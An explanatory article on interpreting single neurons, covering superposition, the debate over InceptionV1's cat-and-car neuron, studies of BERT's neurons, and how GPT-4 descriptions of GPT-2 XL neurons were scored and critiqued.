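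Each feature nevertheless has its own direction, and the network can read the feature along it. When only feature 1 is on, its reading is exactly 1. Features 3 and 4 get −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero, but features 2 and 5 get false readings of 0.31. Elhage and colleagues call these errors interference. Adding a constant of −0.31 to each reading would remove the false ones but also lower the true one to 0.69.

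The code fails when features 1 and 3 are both fully on. Each of them reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while feature 2, which is off, reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. A better method of reading the units wouldn't help, because their activations are (0.19, 0.59), and feature 2 on its own at strength 0.62 produces the same pair, so the activations don't show which features were on. If all five features are fully on, their directions cancel and both units are at zero.

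### Why rare features can share

These failures matter little if the features seldom occur together. Suppose each feature is on in 10% of inputs, independently of the others. When feature 1 is on, the chance that at least one of the other four is also on is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If each feature is on in 1% of inputs, the chance is about 4%. Some of these overlaps do little harm. When neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both on, the readout is 1.31 instead of 1 for each of them, and zero for the other three.

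If the features are equally important and appear one at a time at full strength, the pentagon has a lower average error than a network that gives two features a unit each and drops the other three. The pentagon's squared error is always 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19. The other network makes no error on the two features it keeps and an error of 1 on each of the three it drops, for an average of 0.6.

This depends on ReLU. Without it, the readings of −0.81 would count as errors too, and the pentagon's error would rise to 1.5. Elhage and colleagues found that a purely linear version of their network never stored more features than it had units. The comparison also changes when features are on most of the time. A network that drops such a feature can output its average value and be only slightly wrong, while features in the pentagon collide constantly.

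Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, which makes it easier for features to share them. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features that use these directions interfere only slightly with any other feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, concludes that rare features are good candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference.

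The toy model proves that ordinary training can produce superposition, but it's weaker evidence about 4e:55. Unlike InceptionV1's neurons, the hidden units in the equations above have no nonlinear function, so nothing encourages a feature to line up with a unit. Elhage and colleagues describe real layers as subject to pressure both toward superposition and toward lining features up with units, and their experiments produced neurons with one meaning as well as neurons with several. They also say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

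The other reason is that they had invented the features themselves, so they knew what the features were. In InceptionV1, somebody has to decide whether "cat" and "car" are the features and the neuron a mixture, or whether the neuron responds to a single feature that nobody has named. Elhage and colleagues felt that cat and car are features while "cat+car" is a mixture, but they had trouble defining the difference. They tentatively defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

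### Other routes to a mixed neuron

A neuron can also have several meanings when its layer has enough units to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer has two units and only two features, and the features' directions lie at 45 degrees to the units' axes. Both units then respond to both features. Bau and colleagues deliberately created this condition by rotating AlexNet's axes, and they suspected that batch normalisation causes a milder form of it. Another possible cause is that a network's detection of cars and dogs might be too intertwined for the network to separate them easily. Olah and colleagues rejected this explanation for their car circuit because layer 4c already had a clean car neuron.

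Some evidence suggests that InceptionV1 has features that its single neurons don't show. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on the network's early layers found curve detectors for orientations that the known curve neurons had missed. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with more uniform meanings. These results fit superposition well, but they come from layers that respond to simple patterns such as edges and curves, and 4e:55 is much deeper in the network.

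### "It's a V-shape neuron"

Nick Cammarata, the second author of *Zoom In*, has changed his mind about the cat-and-car neuron. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, where he published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. He argues that he and others misread the standard evidence for superposition, though he describes the essay as a working hypothesis. The argument starts with InceptionV1 and extends to language models, where he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in one model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job.

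In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes the passage on neuron 4e:55. Cammarata had seen a grid of the neuron's images hundreds of times before he first spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might all show. He decided it was a V shape. A cat's face tapers towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle also comes to a point.

He found support in other images. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces, while Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't activate it. Head Topics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October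 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

*Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article with examples from the same network, had already noted that many neurons in layer 4e react to multiple concepts, but that the concepts are usually visually similar. Cammarata goes further and says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose or outline shared by cars, dogs and other objects. When he is stuck on a neuron, he asks himself how he would describe it to someone without using groups of nouns.

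That advice matters for the comparison with words because a neuron that tracks an outline will look polysemantic if we list the objects in its images. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes a stronger statement from Cammarata, who says he used to think of neurons as nouns and now thinks of them "more as control flow". On that view, a dictionary entry should describe what a neuron lets through to the rest of the network and what it blocks.

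Cammarata also reinterprets the car circuit. In the toy model of superposition, the network stores features in overlapping directions and then recovers them with Wᵀ. Cammarata and Olah had assumed that something similar happened downstream of the dog neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing in InceptionV1 recovers the car feature from the combination of neurons over which it supposedly spread. If he is right, the circuit shows only that cars excite some neurons that mostly detect dogs, which could happen because cars and dogs share shapes. He also says he knows of no other published circuit of the kind that superposition requires. The missing recovery step is a better argument against the original example than the V shape is, because other researchers can check it by following the weights.

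### Neurons that branch

Instead of superposition, Cammarata proposes what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one trigger and gains others during training, each an extension of an earlier one. In a language model, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The idea first appeared in a short section of the CLIP paper by Goh and colleagues, which Cammarata co-wrote. That paper's neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip looks like an example.

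In superposition, features can share a neuron because they rarely occur together, whether or not they are alike. Many arrangements would work about equally well, so a researcher can learn almost nothing from the particular combination. In recursive generalization, by contrast, things share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, so the combination is informative.

In linguists' terms, Cammarata thinks that researchers mistook polysemy for homonymy. That makes a neuron more like an ordinary word, since many words acquired their senses through a similar chain of extensions. But a neuron may still have more than one meaning. Each step from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense, yet the two ends have little in common, and nobody could predict the end from the start. If the neuron had grown through spelling alone, it could as easily have branched towards "diet" and "dizzy". Knowing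 why two meanings belong together is useful, but a dictionary would still have to list both.

When a neuron has two or three meanings, Cammarata would still keep them together as one neuron, because the network treats them as similar. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. They disagree partly over definitions. Cammarata cares most about why the meanings share a neuron, while the test for a single meaning is whether a short description covers them.

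### InceptionV1 retrained

When researchers first studied InceptionV1's last layer, they found almost no neurons they could interpret. Cammarata blames architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow", and says that weak tools made the result look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding ordinary architectural improvements that designers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons in the new version are easily interpretable, and that the whole network is broadly legible.

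He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found neurons with broader meanings in the smaller networks, such as one for many kinds of car, and several neurons for particular cars in the larger ones. Finally, he retrained the original architecture, which still produced messy deep layers, and tracked the least legible neurons he could find during training. They seemed to broaden to similar things instead of picking up unrelated ones.

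If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated features to share neurons, a network with the same number of neurons and the same data should have had the same problem. So the comparison is evidence against a simple version of superposition, but it doesn't rule superposition out. A new architecture can change what each layer computes, and the last layer may need to represent fewer features if earlier layers do more. Features may also overlap in weak activations, which are easy to miss when people judge a neuron by the images that activate it most.

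The figure of 99–100% also depends on what counts as interpretable. For comparison, raters confirmed human-written descriptions for about 76% of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. An observer who accepts "V shape" for cats, cars and pool tables will find more readable neurons than one who doesn't, and will also be readier to call a small network's neuron broad when somebody else would call it mixed. Two checks would show how much this matters:

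- People who don't know which network a neuron comes from could describe neurons from both the old and the new last layers. The gap between the two networks should survive.
- The same people could describe sets of images taken at random from several neurons. If they often found a common theme there too, an easily found theme would be weak evidence of a meaning.

The second check matters because Szegedy and colleagues had already found that the top images for random directions look coherent.

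### A meaning or a label fitted afterwards

Almost any two kinds of object have some visible property in common. Cat faces and car fronts are both symmetrical, with a bright spot on each side (an eye or a headlight). "A symmetrical front with two bright spots" fits the two original triggers about as well as "pointed V shape" does. The pool table is evidence for the V shape, since its corner has no eyes or headlights.

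Hyperdimensional gives an example, invented to support Cammarata's view, that also shows how a label can mislead. A neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, racing-bicycle parts, warships, cigarette-wrapping machines and insulin. The list looks like a jumble until somebody realises that all these things are made in Italy. The explanation is satisfying, but the objects were chosen to fit it. With a real neuron, a person starts with the objects and searches thousands of possible properties for one they share, and a search that large will often find something. The neuron would mean "made in Italy" only if it also responded to Italian things that nobody had looked at when choosing the label, and did not respond to similar things from elsewhere.

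The same applies to 4e:55. Pool tables and bullet trains are strong evidence if Cammarata predicted them from the V shape and then looked. If they were already in the grid that suggested the V shape to him, they helped produce the label and can't also test it.

The label needs a firmer definition as well. A dobermann has a long, narrow muzzle and often pointed ears, so somebody who knew only the label might have expected its face to excite the neuron, but it didn't. Perhaps the outline of a dobermann's head is too square, but people can test that explanation only if they judge the outline without knowing the neuron's response. Otherwise they can call an image pointed or round depending on whether it activates the neuron, and the label will never be wrong.

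Two observations from 2020 don't fit well with the idea that the neuron detects only a V shape. *Zoom In* listed cat legs as a third trigger, and a furry leg is not obviously a V. Feature visualisation also produced images with eyes, whiskers, fur and shine. If only the outline mattered, raising the neuron's activation should have produced outlines. Together, these observations suggest that the neuron responds to V shapes most strongly when they have the surface of a cat or a car. In the October revision, the neuron still detects cats and cars, which seems consistent with this.

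### What new images would show

Researchers have run this kind of test on simpler neurons. To show that some InceptionV1 neurons detect curves, Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves in many orientations and checked that the neurons responded to the right ones. They also rotated photographs and watched the activity pass from one curve neuron to the next. The follow-up article *Curve Detectors* sorted images by how strongly they activated the neurons, including images that activated them only weakly, and concluded that any second function must be rare. Neuroscientists test single cells with controlled shapes in much the same way. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair applied the method to units of an image network and found that many were selective for the curvature of an object's boundary. Such a unit could therefore plausibly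 be selective for an outline.

For 4e:55, the useful images are those that have only the shape or only the object. Tapering cat faces and cars seen at an angle don't help, because we would expect a strong response under either account.

| New image | If the neuron means "pointed V shape" | If it combines a cat feature and a car feature |
|---|---|---|
| Flat-faced cat with folded ears | Weak | Strong |
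| Blunt car front seen straight on | Weak | Strong |
| Paper aeroplane | Strong | Weak |
| Plain V drawn in black lines | Strong | Weak |
| Football | Weak or negative | Weak |

A three-dimensional model of a car would make the test more precise. Olah and colleagues had tested a dog-head neuron with a three-dimensional model of a dog's head, seen from many angles. If 4e:55 responds to the V, its activation should rise and fall as the car turns and the outline of its front becomes more or less pointed, whereas a car detector should stay active as long as the front is in view.

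Drawings and odd objects are also imperfect tests, because InceptionV1 learned from photographs and may respond erratically to anything else. The decisive test should therefore use ordinary photographs that played no part in choosing the label, drawn from the whole range of the neuron's activations. One group of people, who know nothing about the neuron, would score how pointed the main shape in each photograph is, and another group would mark whether it shows a cat or a car. The researchers would then compare how well the two sets of marks predict the activation, both overall and separately for cats, cars and everything else. If the pointed examples activate the neuron more in all three groups, the V shape is a meaning the neuron has. If pointedness predicts nothing once we know that a photograph shows a cat, the label merely describes what cats and cars happen to look like.

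The result could fall in between. Pointed cats and pointed cars might activate the neuron strongly, round ones weakly, and paper aeroplanes hardly at all. "V-shaped fronts of cats and cars" would then be the best description, and it would predict the neuron's activity well. But the description would still need to include both objects, and the shape would explain only why one neuron responds to both.

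Retraining offers a separate test of that last point. If the network paired cats with cars arbitrarily, training the original InceptionV1 again from different random weights should usually pair cats with something else. Cats rarely appear in the same place as cars, but the same is true of cats and pianos or lighthouses, so superposition gives no particular reason to expect cars each time. If repeated runs produce a neuron for tapering cat faces and angled cars, the two must share something that the network uses, and researchers could look for it in the weights.

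## Looking for words in the neurons of BERT

Researchers can change an image gradually and see how a neuron's activation changes, but they can't do this with text, because there is nothing halfway between "sofa" and "snail". Two groups still tried to interpret single neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learned by filling in missing words, and both groups used a version with 12 layers and a vocabulary of 30,522 words and word pieces.

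Both groups use "neuron" for one of the 768 numbers in BERT's vector for a position in the text, not for a unit inside an MLP layer. These numbers are computed after the layer sums its units' contributions, so their axes have no special status, and failing to find words in them is weaker evidence about the MLP units.

### Building an input for one neuron

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, adapted feature visualisation, the technique that drew whiskers and shiny car fronts for the cat-and-car neuron. A word normally enters BERT as a list of 30,522 numbers, with a 1 for that word and zeros elsewhere. A table of weights turns the list into the word's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. Baeumel and colleagues let the list take any values, so an input could be a blend such as 0.7 of "sofa" minus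 0.2 of "snail". Feature textualization then has five steps:

1. Choose a neuron, or a group of neurons.
2. Choose the length of the input. In these experiments it was always one word.
3. Fill the list with random numbers and place it between the markers that open and close every BERT input.
4. Run the input through BERT and record the neuron's activation.
5. Work out how each number in the list affects the activation, and change the list so that the activation rises. BERT's weights and the two markers stay fixed.

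The researchers repeated the last two steps 5,000 times. They then turned the list into an embedding and looked for the closest real word by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If a neuron stood for "sofa", its optimised input should be near the embedding of "sofa".

The researchers optimised inputs for 924 neurons, 77 from each layer. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5. The best real word for each neuron, found by trying the whole vocabulary, produced 1.28 on average, about 3% as much. The optimised inputs were also far from any word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.124 to the closest one. "Sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch", 0.33 to "pillows" and 0.15 to "unit". A random vector would have a similarity of about 0.15 to the closest word if BERT's words pointed in independent directions. They don't,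 so that figure is rough, but 0.124 looks like no match.

The words closest to the optimised inputs rarely suggested a theme. For one neuron in the first layer, they were "fuscous", "sicilian" and "snails". For a neuron in the last layer, they included the related words "contradictory" and "conflicting", but "cerambycidae", a family of beetles, ranked between them. For 99.7% of the neurons, the word closest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

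Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't encode words. That is probably right for these 768 numbers, but the 3% figure is weaker support than it looks. The optimised inputs lie in a different part of the embedding space from real words, so nothing like them appeared in BERT's training. The researchers acknowledge that these inputs may be adversarial, meaning that they exploit quirks of the network. Image researchers have the same problem and usually add constraints that keep the image natural, but Baeumel and colleagues did not do this. A neuron that was active only for "sofa" could still be activated thirty times more strongly by some unnatural input that someone reading BERT's state on ordinary text would never see.

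Their standard is also narrower than the test of one meaning. A neuron for the past tense would have a short, accurate description but match no single word. Baeumel and colleagues leave units larger and smaller than a word to future work, along with words in context.

### How many neurons a word needs

They then asked the reverse question, how many neurons together pick out a word. They chose 80 words at random and 20 by hand to include common ones. For each word, they recorded the neurons that were most active when BERT processed it alone, ranking them either by activation or by activation relative to the highest value that any word produced in that neuron. Finally, they optimised an input to raise the average activation of the top 10, 100, 250 or 450 neurons, and checked whether the original word was the closest word to the result.

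| Neurons in the group | Word recovered, plain ranking | Word recovered, relative ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 22% | 48% |
| 250 | 36% | 67% |
| 450 | 53% | 65% |

When the method worked, the next-closest words made sense too. The group of neurons for "crowd" produced an input closest to "crowd", "crowds", "audience" and "audiences". When it failed, the closest words were often random or mostly symbols. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons, and say that ten neurons are certainly too few.

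Neurons chosen for their response to "crowd" unsurprisingly lead back to "crowd", and the researchers grant that the selection may seem circular. Small groups may also fail for another reason. The optimiser can easily find a strange input that activates ten neurons, but far fewer strange inputs will activate 250 at once. The figure of 250 may therefore partly reflect how many constraints the optimiser needs before it finds a real word.

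Suppose the estimate is right anyway, and each of the 30,522 vocabulary entries has a group of 250 neurons. The researchers count 9,216 neurons at a word's position across the 12 layers, so the average neuron would belong to the groups of at least 828 entries. That would be a distributed code of the kind Hinton and colleagues described, and knowing that one neuron is active would tell a reader very little about which word is present.

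### One neuron, three meanings

Real sentences avoid the problem of unnatural inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey, cites criticisms of synthesised inputs which suggest that examples from real data may be better for interpretation. But Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues had already found, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), that real sentences can mislead in another way.

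They ran sentences from four collections through BERT:

- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 passages from a question-answering data set based on Wikipedia
- 203,736 passages from Wikipedia at large
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

For each sentence, the researchers took the 768 numbers in BERT's final layer at the opening marker, a common way to get one vector for a whole sentence. Then they picked a neuron and read the sentences that gave it the highest values.

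The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears mean. The top sentences in the question-answering data began with dates, such as the day in 1940 when a British pilot rammed a German bomber. The top sentences from novels described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone who had seen only one of these collections would have confidently described the neuron in a way that the other two contradicted.

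To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, each from a single collection. A set held either a neuron's top ten sentences, the top ten along a random direction, or ten sentences picked at random. Two people judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. A pattern could be any property that at least three of the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length.

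| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| The top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| The collection at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns varied between collections, and a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, much as Szegedy and colleagues had found for images. In Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment, neurons were clearly easier to interpret than random axes, but those units come straight after a nonlinear function, and these BERT neurons do not. With only five to eight neuron sets per collection, the study could have missed a moderate difference between neurons and random directions.

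### Why the patterns appear

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. The first is that each collection is a narrow slice of English. A linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from using its 768 numbers, so the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's space. They also compared the activations of the top ten sentences across pairs of collections. In 62% of cases, all ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than all ten from the other, so anyone who described the neuron from the weaker collection was treating moderate activations as the strongest.

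Their second explanation is for why the sentences show any pattern at all. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the ten sentences furthest out in any direction are likely to include several neighbours, which share a topic whatever the direction represents. The researchers call such a cluster a local concept. They use "global concept" for one that becomes steadily more common as one moves in a certain direction from anywhere in the space, and "dataset-level concept" for one that does so only within the region that one dataset's sentences occupy.

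To test this, they measured how closely the similarities among a set's top sentences matched the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The match was closer for sets with a pattern (0.026) than for sets without one (0.010). The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, so local clusters may be only part of the explanation.

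Some unusual sentences were among the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question, about a slang word in a Dr. Dre lyric, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most isolated 1% of Quora questions took 48% of all top-ten places. Several neurons were most active for nested quotation marks, which also appear in the three song questions for neuron 221. Removing the most isolated 1% or even 10% of the questions did not eliminate the illusion.

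The last explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. In 15 of the 29 random sets, at least one of the two people found a pattern. Individuals also differed widely in how many patterns they reported. One reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 directions.

The researchers did find some stable meanings when they looked beyond the sentences that activated a neuron most. They took 915 tokens (words or pieces of words) that were common in all four collections, divided the sentences into five equal bands by a neuron's activation, and counted each token in each band. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, but chance alone would produce almost none. The tokens that showed these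 trends most often were common words such as "can", "is" and "are". The count for "can" changed steadily along 120 different neurons, so these neurons carry consistent information, but none of them is the neuron for "can".

### Learning a word from its extreme uses

Reading a neuron from its strongest examples gives a meaning that depends on the text searched and may not fit the neuron's weaker activations. Similarly, someone who learned the word "hot" only from its most extreme uses would associate it with the centres of stars if they read astronomy books, or with chillies if they read cookery books. Neither meaning would help much with a warm plate. Searching a larger collection doesn't fix this if all the text is of one kind.

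The strongest examples also leave out the inputs that don't activate the neuron. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that activates for pets. Their six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. People who see only the dogs and the cat will accept "animal" as readily as "pet", because both words fit. They need the other three pictures, which don't activate the neuron, to see that "animal" is too broad. Similarly, ten song questions at the top of neuron 221's list don't show whether other song questions activate it.

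A safer reading would, like the V-shape test proposed for 4e:55, use examples from every level of activation. BERT's 768 numbers mostly lie between −1 and 1, so this includes the negative end, which the top ten never show. A safer reading would also draw on:

- Text from several unlike collections, ranked separately so that one collection can't fill the whole list.
- Text that fits the proposed description, chosen without looking at the activations.
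- Top examples for random directions, and random text, judged by people who don't know which is which.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a description on a second collection of text, and they also used random directions as controls. Testing on a second collection can expose a wrong description, but showing that neurons are better units to describe than random directions requires the random controls.

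### Dataset dependence after BERT

Both studies concern BERT, a small model from 2018, and neither establishes what the MLP units of a current model do. Later researchers have nevertheless kept running into the problem of sampling. Evaluations usually ask people to judge a description against the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) instead compares the description with the neuron's activation across all inputs. *NeuronScope* gives a neuron separate explanations, which would suit neuron 221, but its method still starts from text that activates the neuron strongly.

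The most direct later measurement concerns the entries of sparse autoencoders. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had one language model describe each entry and another score how well the description fitted the entry's activity. They studied two models, Pythia-160M and the much newer Apertus-8B, and repeated the test with examples from the Pile and C4 (both broad mixtures of text), Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub.

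The average scores changed little from one collection to another, but the scores of individual entries were unstable. The researchers measured the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between entries, where anything below 0.5 counts as poor. Across collections, this share was between 0.02 and 0.41, depending on the model and the scoring method. When the researchers drew new examples from the same collection, it was never above 0.35 and was sometimes about zero.

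Some of this is legitimate, since an entry that is active only for computer code should do badly on Wikipedia, and that doesn't make its description worse. But the Pile and C4 are similar kinds of text, and on one scoring method, the ten best-described entries on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than two random picks would. Automatic comparisons of the descriptions' wording gave high similarity throughout, which may mean that the descriptions changed less than BERT's did. A researcher who checked only whether the descriptions agreed would therefore have missed the instability.

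## Describing the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, in 2023 and 2026

Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to judge 87 sets of ten sentences, but a dictionary for a whole language model needs a description of every neuron, which is more than people can write by hand. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in all. Describing them at five minutes each would take one person about 13 years of full-time work.

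In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, to describe the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Cammarata, who had the initial idea, now argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape.

### Scoring a description by prediction

The procedure has three steps, which the researchers ran on every neuron:

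1. GPT-4 reads excerpts of text marked with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
2. GPT-4 receives only the description and predicts the neuron's activation at each token of some further excerpts.
3. A program compares the predictions with the neuron's actual activations on those excerpts. The score is the correlation between the two, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

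The second step is a version of the test of one meaning, since a description that fits the neuron should let a reader predict when it will be active. For example, using invented activations and treating each word as one token, suppose a neuron responds mainly to "stop" when it follows "don't". GPT-4 might describe it broadly or narrowly.

| Word | Actual activation | Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | Predicted from "'stop' after 'don't'" |
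|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| don't | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| here | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| because | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| that | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a for the actual activations, p for the predictions and a bar for an average, the score is:

score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

This gives 75 / √(68 × 87.5), or 0.97, for the narrow description and 80 / √(68 × 150), or 0.79, for the broad one. Halving every prediction would leave both scores unchanged, because correlation depends on the pattern of the predictions and not on their scale.

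A more direct score would test whether the predictions can replace the neuron. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain this alternative in notes for a university class. The researcher runs the language model with the predicted activations in place of the real ones and measures how far its output moves. The researcher then does the same with the neuron fixed at its average activation:

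ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted values) / (change in output with the average value)

A score of 1 means the predictions work as well as the neuron itself, and 0 means they work no better than its average activation. Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation instead because it takes less compute, and checked it against people's preferences among descriptions. Researchers later used similar scores to compare neurons with the entries of sparse autoencoders.

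### Most descriptions scored poorly

In its announcement of the paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. By GPT-4's estimate, these descriptions account for most of what the neurons do when they are most active. The vast majority of the other descriptions scored poorly. The method worked worse on larger models, and the team suspected that later layers were harder to explain.

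The researchers called most of the best-described neurons "not very interesting", and GPT-4 gave poor descriptions of many that they did find interesting. The neurons they picked out themselves included some for similes and one for breaks in a pattern.

Another figure from the project, 1.7%, became better known. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4's descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, so these neurons scored above about 0.71. Cammarata's 2026 essay gives 1.7% as the share of neurons interpretable by the project's "most generous measure", which is almost certainly the same result.

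A low score can have several causes. GPT-4 may have written a bad description of a neuron that has a good one. OpenAI found plenty of evidence for this. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, and scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

A neuron may also have no short description because it responds to many distinct things. The LessWrong essay gives superposition as a likely cause in many cases, but it also includes an example that doesn't need superposition. A layer can multiply two numbers by using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. With x = 3 and y = 2, that is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. A neuron that helps compute the first term is active when x is large and when y is large, so someone varying one number at a time would find two seemingly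 unrelated triggers. The neuron simply tracks the sum, but that is hard to see from a list of the inputs that activate it.

The neuron may also represent a single thing for which the describer has no word. In a comment on the essay, a reader imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics examining a direction that tracks entropy. The direction is more active when a system is warmer, but also when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it is polysemantic. A low score is consistent with any of these cases. The 1.7% is therefore the share of neurons that GPT-4 described successfully, and only a lower limit on the share that have one meaning.

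### Two kinds of error

The high scores turned out to be doubtful too. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's released data, about 0.6% of the model. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else. A description can fail in two ways:

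- It covers an input that doesn't activate the neuron (a false positive).
- It leaves out an input that does (a false negative).

The researchers looked for false positives by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. They looked for false negatives by searching a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and having GPT-3.5 judge whether each fit the description. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

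On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the inputs that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered 50% of the inputs that activated the neurons. The harmonic mean of these two figures, called F1, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with randomly chosen neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's descriptions had captured something. But the scores that GPT-4 had assigned to these descriptions had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so they did not show which descriptions were better.

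The mistakes were often odd. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, described as responding to the word "most" and to comparisons, was active in "most people" but not in "most talented".

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, a stricter standard than OpenAI had claimed for the descriptions. A description could miss half the cases in which a neuron is active and still be right about its main role, because the neuron may respond strongly to one thing and faintly to many others. But the low cut-off makes the other test easier, because even a faint response counts as a success. The 64% result is therefore more damaging, since it means that more than a third of the time a neuron wasn't even slightly active on an input its description covered.

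### How a wrong description gets a high score

Huang and colleagues traced the problem to the choice of excerpts. GPT-4's score used ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random from the training text. Suppose a neuron is active only for "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, but it can still score a perfect 1 unless one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If 0.1% of excerpts do, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

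The invented neuron for "stop" after "don't" has the same weakness. The broad description lost points only because the excerpt included a bus stop. Without it, the two descriptions would make the same predictions and get the same score. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses a similar example to argue that a description's simulation score rises when it covers everything that activates the neuron and barely falls when it covers too much. Bills and colleagues had noticed that descriptions tended to be too broad, and their paper credits Leo Gao with noticing this first and with finding a real "don't stop" neuron.

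Oikarinen and colleagues turned this kind of criticism into a general check on scoring methods. They put 19 existing methods into one framework and proposed two sanity tests. The Missing Labels Test removes some of the inputs that a description should cover, and the Extra Labels Test adds inputs that it should not cover. A sensible score should fall in both tests.

Suppose, as a simple example of how scores fail, that a neuron has an activation of 5 on 100 words out of a million and zero on the rest, and that a correct description covers exactly those 100.

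- Some methods measure only recall, the share of activating inputs that the description covers. If the description grows to cover 100 further, irrelevant words, recall is still 100%.
- Other methods subtract the average activation on uncovered words from the average on covered ones. If the description shrinks to cover only 50 of the 100 words, the average on covered words is still 5. The average on the others rises from 0 to 0.00025, so the difference hardly changes.
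- Correlation over all million words does better. With the 100 irrelevant words added, it falls from 1 to about 0.71.

Correlation was therefore a reasonable choice for Bills and colleagues, but their sample was a problem because random excerpts would seldom contain any of the 100 irrelevant words. Oikarinen and colleagues list mixing top and random inputs, and scoring by recall alone, among the common practices that fail their tests. They conclude that nobody should rely on any of these practices by itself.

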